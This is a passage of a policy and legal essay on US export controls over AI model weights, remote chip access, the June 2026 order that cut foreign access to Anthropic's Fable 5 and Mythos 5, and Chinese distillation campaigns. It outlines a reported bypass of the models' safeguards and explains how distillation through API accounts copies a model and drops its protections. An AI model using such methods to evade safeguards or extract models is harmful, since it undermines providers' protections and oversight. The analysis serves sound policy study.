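The rule dealt with theft most directly in its storage conditions, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws. Data centres that held controlled weights under the exception had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff, watch for insiders who might leak the weights, and keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data.

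One condition required the operator to limit the output rate of every connection to the weights to what its legitimate purpose required. If somebody could extract the whole file through a connection within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, well-secured API. If Linnet's file is one terabyte, a thief could extract it in six months (about 15.8 million seconds) at 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than almost any home broadband line. Nearly every useful connection would therefore have come under the API requirement.

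These precautions are fairly demanding, and they make sense for a file that is so large compared with the answers it produces. Their weakness is that they covered only storage abroad, because BIS wanted American weights to leave the country only under strict security. A developer that kept its weights in California had no new duty under the rule to protect them. A thief needs only one copy and will presumably take whichever is easiest to steal. The licence requirement itself would have done little to stop spies, since they would not have applied for a licence.

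It is hard to say how much theft the conditions would have prevented, because Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public thefts. Guards, vetting and limits on output should stop a careless contractor or an ordinary criminal, and would at least slow an intelligence service. Data centres had until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions, but by then the government had been saying for eight months that it wouldn't enforce them.

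### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

By then the government had changed, and the rule faced a lot of opposition. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes protests from industry and from American allies. The objections are understandable. Chip companies would have needed a licence or an exception for sales almost anywhere, and BIS would have capped how much computing power most countries could buy. Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union, were not among the favoured countries. These complaints mostly concerned the chip controls. The weights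 control affected far fewer companies, and BIS had already removed much of its burden by exempting published models and weaker closed ones, but it was dropped with the rest of the rule.

The announcement did not repeal the regulation, however. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to consider whether the announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to block it. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress.

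The GAO answered on May 12, 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, it found that Congress could not yet review the plan to rescind the rule, because the plan was not a final decision. Congress could review the instruction not to enforce the rule, because it covered every exporter and suspended requirements they would otherwise have had to meet. The department had argued that the instruction was a matter of internal procedure, but its claim that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" weakened that argument.

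Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. BIS continued not to enforce it, but the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and a press release announcing non-enforcement offers little protection if a later administration reverses the policy. A cautious developer therefore still had to check its weights against 4E091 a year after the announcement.

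BIS removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, along with most of the rest of the rule, but kept a couple of the provisions on chips. It had announced the rescission in May 2025, and some accounts use that date. The control on weights was law for 22 months, and BIS never used it against anyone in that time.

### Controlling a service through its chips

The repeal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also created a new control, section 744.24. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said they wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on chips through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI.)

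If a company in Japan buys several thousand advanced American chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the rental is not an export under the 2009 opinion. Section 744.24 applies to the chips instead. Their supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre using them will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS can therefore regulate a service without arguing that it is an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that the old position on remote access survived but had become materially narrower.

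The control also applies after the chips are sold. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that bought chips to serve Japanese customers may need a licence if it later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. This suggests the control covers running models as well as training them, since the exemption would otherwise be less necessary.

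A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 points, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed the newer H200 below 21,000 points, so it would take more than 570 H200s.

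It's worth working out what 760 of these chips can do:

- Dividing 12,000,000 by 8 bits gives a combined top speed of 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second.
- Training runs never use all of that. At 40%, the chips would perform 6 × 10^17 operations a second.
- At that speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 167 million seconds, or 5.3 years.

With 16-bit numbers, which the H100 handles at half the speed, it would take more than ten years. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 16,000 H100s.

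So the new threshold is far below what anyone needs to train a model that 4E091 would have covered. BIS may have wanted a margin of safety, and there are good reasons for one. In a month, 760 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is more than enough to fine-tune a large model or train a smaller one on another model's answers. They could also run a finished model for many users. A control on chips can therefore cover activities that a control on weights does not, including some uses of open-weight models.

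The control also has gaps. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that work together as a unit, so a customer could rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres. That would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for running five copies of an existing model. BIS aimed the control at data centres overseas, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to be outside it. The control also applies only if the supplier knows what the chips are for. BIS tells suppliers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but a determined customer can make that difficult.

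Industry has only begun to object to the new rule, which is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over where BIS set the threshold and how it adds up linked data centres. Companies with several sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal "contestable", and data-centre companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to worry about those statements.

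The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. Linnet's developer can now send the file to the laboratory in São Paulo without the licence that BIS would probably have refused, unless another restriction applies, such as one on known weapons uses or an order to a particular company like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The laboratory may have more trouble getting chips to run the model, because under the same November rule BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies.

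## The June 2026 order to cut foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's chip rule of November 2026 restricted a service without having to call it an export. Five months earlier, on June 12, the department had tried a more direct approach, telling Anthropic that the company needed an export licence before foreign nationals could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic ran both as hosted models and could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it switched them off for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the United States had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

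### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards were important for keeping this ability from its users.

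The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of those safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic said it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and the company refused.

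At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

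On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and lifted the ban for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the arrangement a "fragile truce".

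When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick had already mentioned promises of this kind in his June 26 letter, so the government presumably lifted the order partly in return for them. But Anthropic published them as its own undertakings, and they are much vaguer than the conditions of an ordinary licence.

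### Checking nationality

Export rules generally count anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person. A company that ships machine tools can usually identify its few hundred buyers, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up for such services with an email address and don't state their nationality. Their location is easy to fake, and even an accurate location would not reveal the citizenship of an engineer in San Francisco.

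Anthropic would have needed to check immigration papers as well as passports, because an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States may use a controlled item freely, but one on a work visa may not. Checking only the company that held an account would also have missed some foreign users. Legion LegalTech, for example, is an American software company in San Jose, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada.

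HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the government issued a similar order again, the company might therefore be able to cut off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, but a very large number of people would have to prove who they are to use a chatbot.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since a way around Fable's safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Romania. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still offered the models, with the same flaw, to every American. The shutdown protected against more misuse than the order required only because Anthropic could not sort them.

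### A letter to one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The EAR let BIS inform a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department has regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Broader public rules have often followed.

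Private letters suit that purpose fairly well. The supplier knows what it is selling and who is buying, officials may have secret information about the buyer, and the goods might ship before BIS could finish a public rule. The letter to Anthropic named a product instead of a suspicious buyer and covered every foreign person, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

The letters also avoid much of the review that an ordinary licence gets. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic. Blocking all shipments may therefore require fewer agencies than approving one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the decision was based on a risk evaluation. He said this work was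 done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

One of the two legal authorities Lutnick cited, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the concern does not easily explain why the order also covered Canadians. A Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian, but could also pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans.

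The other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on "emerging" technologies that are essential to national security. It isn't tied to particular countries, so it fits a worldwide order better. But Congress requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had taken these steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

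Both powers apply to exports, so Commerce still had to identify what Anthropic was exporting. Under the Act, as published on GovInfo, the president must control exports of "items". The Act separately covers Americans' activities related to specific dangers, including nuclear explosives, missiles and chemical or biological weapons. Commerce might have used the provision on activities to bar Anthropic from helping a particular foreign weapons programme, without claiming that an answer from Fable was an export of Fable. Instead, it required a licence for the models themselves.

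### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control.

The order might have meant the model weights. They are the easiest to fit into export law, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on the weights would have restricted foreign employees who work with them and left Fable available to everyone else. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The entry for weights, 4E091, was still on the control list in June, but BIS was not enforcing it and Lutnick did not cite it.

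Perhaps the government meant the models' outputs. The EAR's definition of "technology" includes information needed to develop or use another controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. If Fable gave someone in Brazil details they lacked for building such a tool, that answer might be a controlled export. There would be no dispute about whether Anthropic had released anything, because the user would have received the information.

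This theory is plausible for a small number of answers, but it can't easily support a ban on all of them. A Canadian who asks Fable to tidy up a legal brief gets nothing that helps with a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual outputs or name the controlled items they might help someone make. To justify a total ban, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the point the parties disputed.

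The third possibility is that the letter covered any use of the running model, and both Anthropic and the government acted as though it did. The letter's central sentence restricts the "export, re-export, or transfer" of the models and doesn't mention access. Anthropic could have argued under the 2014 cloud-software opinion that API customers received no export, and kept serving them. The company understandably didn't try, since it faced possible criminal penalties and had an hour and a half to decide. Lutnick's June 26 letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, spoke of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, so he evidently thought that access required permission.

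### Does an answer release the model?

For a foreigner inside the United States, the legal question is whether using Fable "releases" its technology to them. Fable's users send requests and receive replies, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. Since BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, Harvard Law Review called the government's reading "a considerable stretch". For a user abroad, the government would need to show that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, but only the model's answers had crossed the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

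The government's best reply is that a rival can acquire some of Fable's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs, so giving a rival an account arguably gives away part of the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has often complained about Chinese companies doing this. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

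Opponents point to object code, which a company may give to a foreigner in the United States even though engineers can sometimes reverse engineer it. This comparison supports their argument less well for users abroad, because emailing object code to Beijing is an export. Even then, the company has to send the code, whereas Anthropic did not send the model.

Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the argument supports, at most, limits on customers who collect answers in bulk. It doesn't show that a lawyer who asks three questions a day has received the model.

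Treating access as release creates another problem. The EAR exempt software that a company has made widely available to the public, and according to the Harvard Law Review, this gives Anthropic a plausible argument that the controls don't apply. If letting people use Fable 5 counts as releasing it to them, then Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people, which looks a lot like publishing it. The government could answer that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers may do, but that answer works better for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, than for Fable 5.

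Other laws might have suited a service better. The Treasury, for example, already uses a sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the act protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead add an entry to the control list describing the technical features that worry it. Developers would then know which models the government considered sensitive, but BIS would still have to show that using one remotely is an export.

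### The Remote Access Security Act and Legion's lawsuit

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items that the EAR already control. Its sponsor, New York Republican Mike Lawler, told Congress that current "physical export controls" did not cover such access and that China could therefore use American technology "through the cloud". He evidently thought BIS lacked this power, and the House presumably agreed.

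A court would not treat this as conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law. But the bill is consistent with the position BIS had taken in its letters to cloud companies since 2009, which makes the inference fairly strong. Even if the bill had become law, the government would first have had to establish that Fable was a controlled item, because the bill covers only remote access to such items.

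In mid-November, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that the bill had passed the House. Tang mentioned no vote in the Senate, where members were working on other bills about chips and AI. By then BIS had turned to sales of chips to foreign data centres, which Johnson (2026) described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS has much clearer authority over chip exports than over conversations with a model that stays in the country.

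Legion LegalTech, which makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, had built Fable 5 into its products. On June 23 it sued the government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion claimed it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the export statute. Legion also argued that no entry on the control list covered access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

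Anthropic did not join the suit. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left Legion with much less to ask the court for, and no ruling had become public by early December. The case may end as Philip Karn's encryption case did, with the plaintiff getting what it wanted and the legal question still open. Courts can sometimes hear a case after the government has backed down if the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion could cite Kessler's July testimony, reported by S&P Global, that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting AI models.

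### What the shutdown did for safety

For 18 days, nobody could use Fable 5 for a cyberattack or collect its answers to train another model. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to reach everything Mythos 5 can do, this would have been a real gain because attackers would have lost the best tool available.

The public evidence suggests that Amazon's team found something much less serious than Sacks described. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but it wasn't alone in reaching it. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". The government has published no evidence for Sacks's description.

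Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by changing the service. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable way to keep customers working, but it makes it hard to believe that the original flaw was very dangerous.

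The shutdown took the models away from people using them for protection. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access in the middle of its evaluation. So did the organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. BitsMinds, a news site, reported that 76 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter to Lutnick, complaining, "You’ve taken the best models away from the defenders." Attackers lost the models too, but because Anthropic had vetted the users of Mythos 5, withdrawing that model probably hurt defenders much more than attackers.

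The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's models for two weeks. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) overstate the effect of such a ban when they argue that it locks out most engineers at American labs. Their reason is that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, but many of these engineers are citizens or permanent residents whom the order didn't cover. Still, losing even a fifth of the people who understand a safeguard would seriously hinder a lab that has to repair it quickly.

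Other companies' models stayed available throughout. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases responses to the order. The marketing may well have been, but training a large model takes more than a few days. An American order to Anthropic could not have stopped either release.

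These open models weaken the case for blocking the ordinary bug-hunting in Amazon's report. Controlling Mythos 5 could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic says no other model could match its hacking ability. A government could sensibly want to keep that ability from people who would misuse it while accepting that simpler help is available everywhere.

The longer-term effect may be worse for safety. Foreign companies have learned that they can lose access to an American model on a Friday evening, and the most obvious protection is a model they can download. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, up from under 2% in late 2024. That rise came before the order, but if the order pushes more customers toward downloadable models, they will be using models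 that no provider can monitor or withdraw.

### A power to withdraw a model

Governments should still be able to shut a model down. Anthropic withdrew both models from every user in the world within hours, which nobody could do with published weights. If a hosted model turned out to give ordinary people workable help with a biological weapon, a government would need to be able to require the same.

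Relying on Anthropic to act by itself would be unwise. When the letter arrived, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had last been valued at more than $900 billion. It had a strong incentive to conclude that a flaw in its newest product was minor, and it might have concluded the same about a serious one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued a few days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

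Officials need a test for when to use such a power, and Hoefer describes two. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model gives attackers much that they can't already get elsewhere. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify acting, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the capability test is easier to apply, and that there is a serious argument for it, since officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late.

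The incremental test seems better for deciding whether to withdraw a hosted model. A capability test would justify shutting down nearly every advanced model, and the provider of a hosted model can still cut off access later if the evidence gets worse, though harm done in the meantime may be permanent. The incremental test can also become looser over time. Once one dangerous model is on sale, the next developer can say that its own adds little, and after several rounds the public may have access to a model that nobody would have approved at the start. Officials would need to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its competitors.

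Anthropic has proposed a way to grade safeguard failures, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A bypass would be graded on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. These criteria are sensible, and officials could have used them in June. But companies have an interest in low scores, so a government would want its own testers to do the scoring. CAISI already runs such tests, but Hoefer argues that they lack a published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

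The decision also has to be fair to the company. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had shown Anthropic the evidence and let it try to fix the problem, whether it had tested other companies' models the same way, and who would decide when to restore access. Equal treatment matters especially here because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of spite, but the officials had published no criteria that would let anyone rule it out.

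Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about speed, because a government may have to act before it can finish a public rule, and sometimes on evidence it can't publish. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to justify the suspension to a court within a couple of weeks. Lutnick's order had no such deadline and was to last "until further notice".

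## Copying a model through its API: the distillation campaigns and Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying it to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model released six days earlier. Moonshot was accused of collecting Fable's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. Nobody claimed that it had stolen Fable's weights. An export control on weights can't stop this kind of copying, and the other laws that might apply address it only partly. For now, the main obstacle is whatever the provider of the copied model does to protect itself.

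### What a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes by giving a probability to every fragment of text that could come next and then picking one. If someone asks Linnet for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%.

In the classic form of distillation, the developer can see all of these probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for a fragment v, and q(v) is the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to make this number as small as possible:

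loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

The sum runs over every possible fragment, and the developer repeats the calculation at each position in the text. If the student starts with 50% for Canberra, 40% for Sydney and 10% for Melbourne, the loss is 0.74 (using natural logarithms). The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From one question, the student learns the right answer, the most common mistake and roughly how common that mistake is.

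Companies do this legitimately with their own models, and with open models whose licences allow it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry group, notes that they can also train the student on the teacher's inner activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Customers of a hosted model normally get only text.

A rival with only an API account therefore trains the student to find the teacher's written answers as likely as possible. If the teacher answers question x with the fragments y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, training tries to maximise:

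score = log q(y₁ | x) + log q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the next fragment of the teacher's answer, given the question and the answer so far. With enough answers, the student learns the same probabilities as it would with the first method, because the teacher produces each answer about as often as its probability implies. But this takes far more questions. Nine times out of ten the rival would see only "Canberra", and it would have to ask more than 700 times to estimate the 8% for Sydney to within about one percentage point.

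Final answers are also a poor way to teach a model to reason. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and a student model that memorises it hasn't learned how to solve other problems. The steps leading to the answer are much more useful, so providers try to hide their models' reasoning and rivals try to get it. A rival can also have the teacher model grade the student's attempts, then train the student to earn higher grades.

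Training on a model's written answers can transfer much of its ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained several smaller models on about 800,000 written answers, most of them from its own R1 model. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 80% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%. This is strong evidence for mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It is weaker evidence for broad factual knowledge, because a model can't learn a fact from answers that never mention it.

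Safeguards transfer much less reliably. The filters and monitoring on the provider's servers don't transfer at all. The student will learn the teacher's refusals only if the rival asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals in its training data. A company collecting answers about programming has no reason to do either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's protections. Anthropic gave no measurements, but the reasoning is sound.

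Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a student model can pick up its teacher's quirks from data that never mention them, such as a fondness for owls from lists of numbers. In principle, caution might spread the same way. But the effect largely disappeared when the student and teacher started from different underlying models, as a rival's student and an American teacher normally would. The rival decides whether to train its student to refuse dangerous requests.

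### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

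Anthropic noticed many accounts asking for the same narrow abilities in similar ways. The sixteen million exchanges averaged only about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. A programmer working with a coding agent could plausibly send that many requests in a week, so volume alone is little evidence of copying. The individual questions didn't stand out either, because one request for careful data analysis looks much like another.

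Anthropic said it linked the accounts to particular companies with high confidence, partly because technical records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and published a summary rather than the underlying records, but it also had better access to those records than anyone else.

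DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek had used more than five times as many answers to distil its own R1 into small models. In some of the exchanges it asked Claude to grade answers, and in others it asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. The exchanges might have been useful, but they can't account for much of the knowledge in DeepSeek's models.

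By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had described further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, roughly 64 times the February average. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

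Reuters also reported an allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. According to Anthropic, the customers hadn't agreed to this, and some of the conversations contained sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the copying would have been harder to spot because the questions came from real customers. Some people using a Chinese chatbot would also have sent sensitive information to an American company without knowing it.

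The US government made its own accusations in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of fragments of text from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

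Their boldest claim was that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy, rather than a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak, because the number of answers a company collects doesn't measure how much its model improved by training on them.

The advisory also contains some odd details. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 didn't come out until that August and Sonnet 4.5 until September. Perhaps the agencies had later DeepSeek models in mind. They also counted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets people use it freely. These slips are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's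 claims on which model was copied from which, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Fable

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation about Kimi K3 in a post on X. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale and had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, in breach of export rules (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence for the distillation claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

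Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, joked in reply that Moonshot deserved a Guinness World Record for researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. He wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. His post appears in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Xia had the wrong release date for Fable 5. Anthropic first released it on June 9 and switched it off on June 12, so customers had about three more days of access than he counted. Even so, they had fewer than three weeks of access before K3 appeared, and nobody could have trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in that time.

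However, Moonshot wouldn't have needed to train the whole model after June 9. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, which takes months, and then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to reason, write software and use tools. Moonshot could have finished the first stage before Fable existed and used Fable's answers in the second. Anthropic says Alibaba held nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude on its busiest day. At that rate, a million exchanges would take about eight hours.

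Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy, according to the Chinese news article *Kimi K3*. He credited its performance to original work on its architecture and training. He said one new method got as much from 20 trillion tokens of training text as developers would normally get from 40 trillion. The article also reported that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and strongly criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not explain the model's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies complaining about distillation.

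A rough calculation supports them, at least on the quantity of data. By September, Anthropic had linked more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). At a generous 5,000 fragments of text per exchange, the fragments would total 115 billion, or about 0.6% of 20 trillion, so K3 must have learned mostly from other sources.

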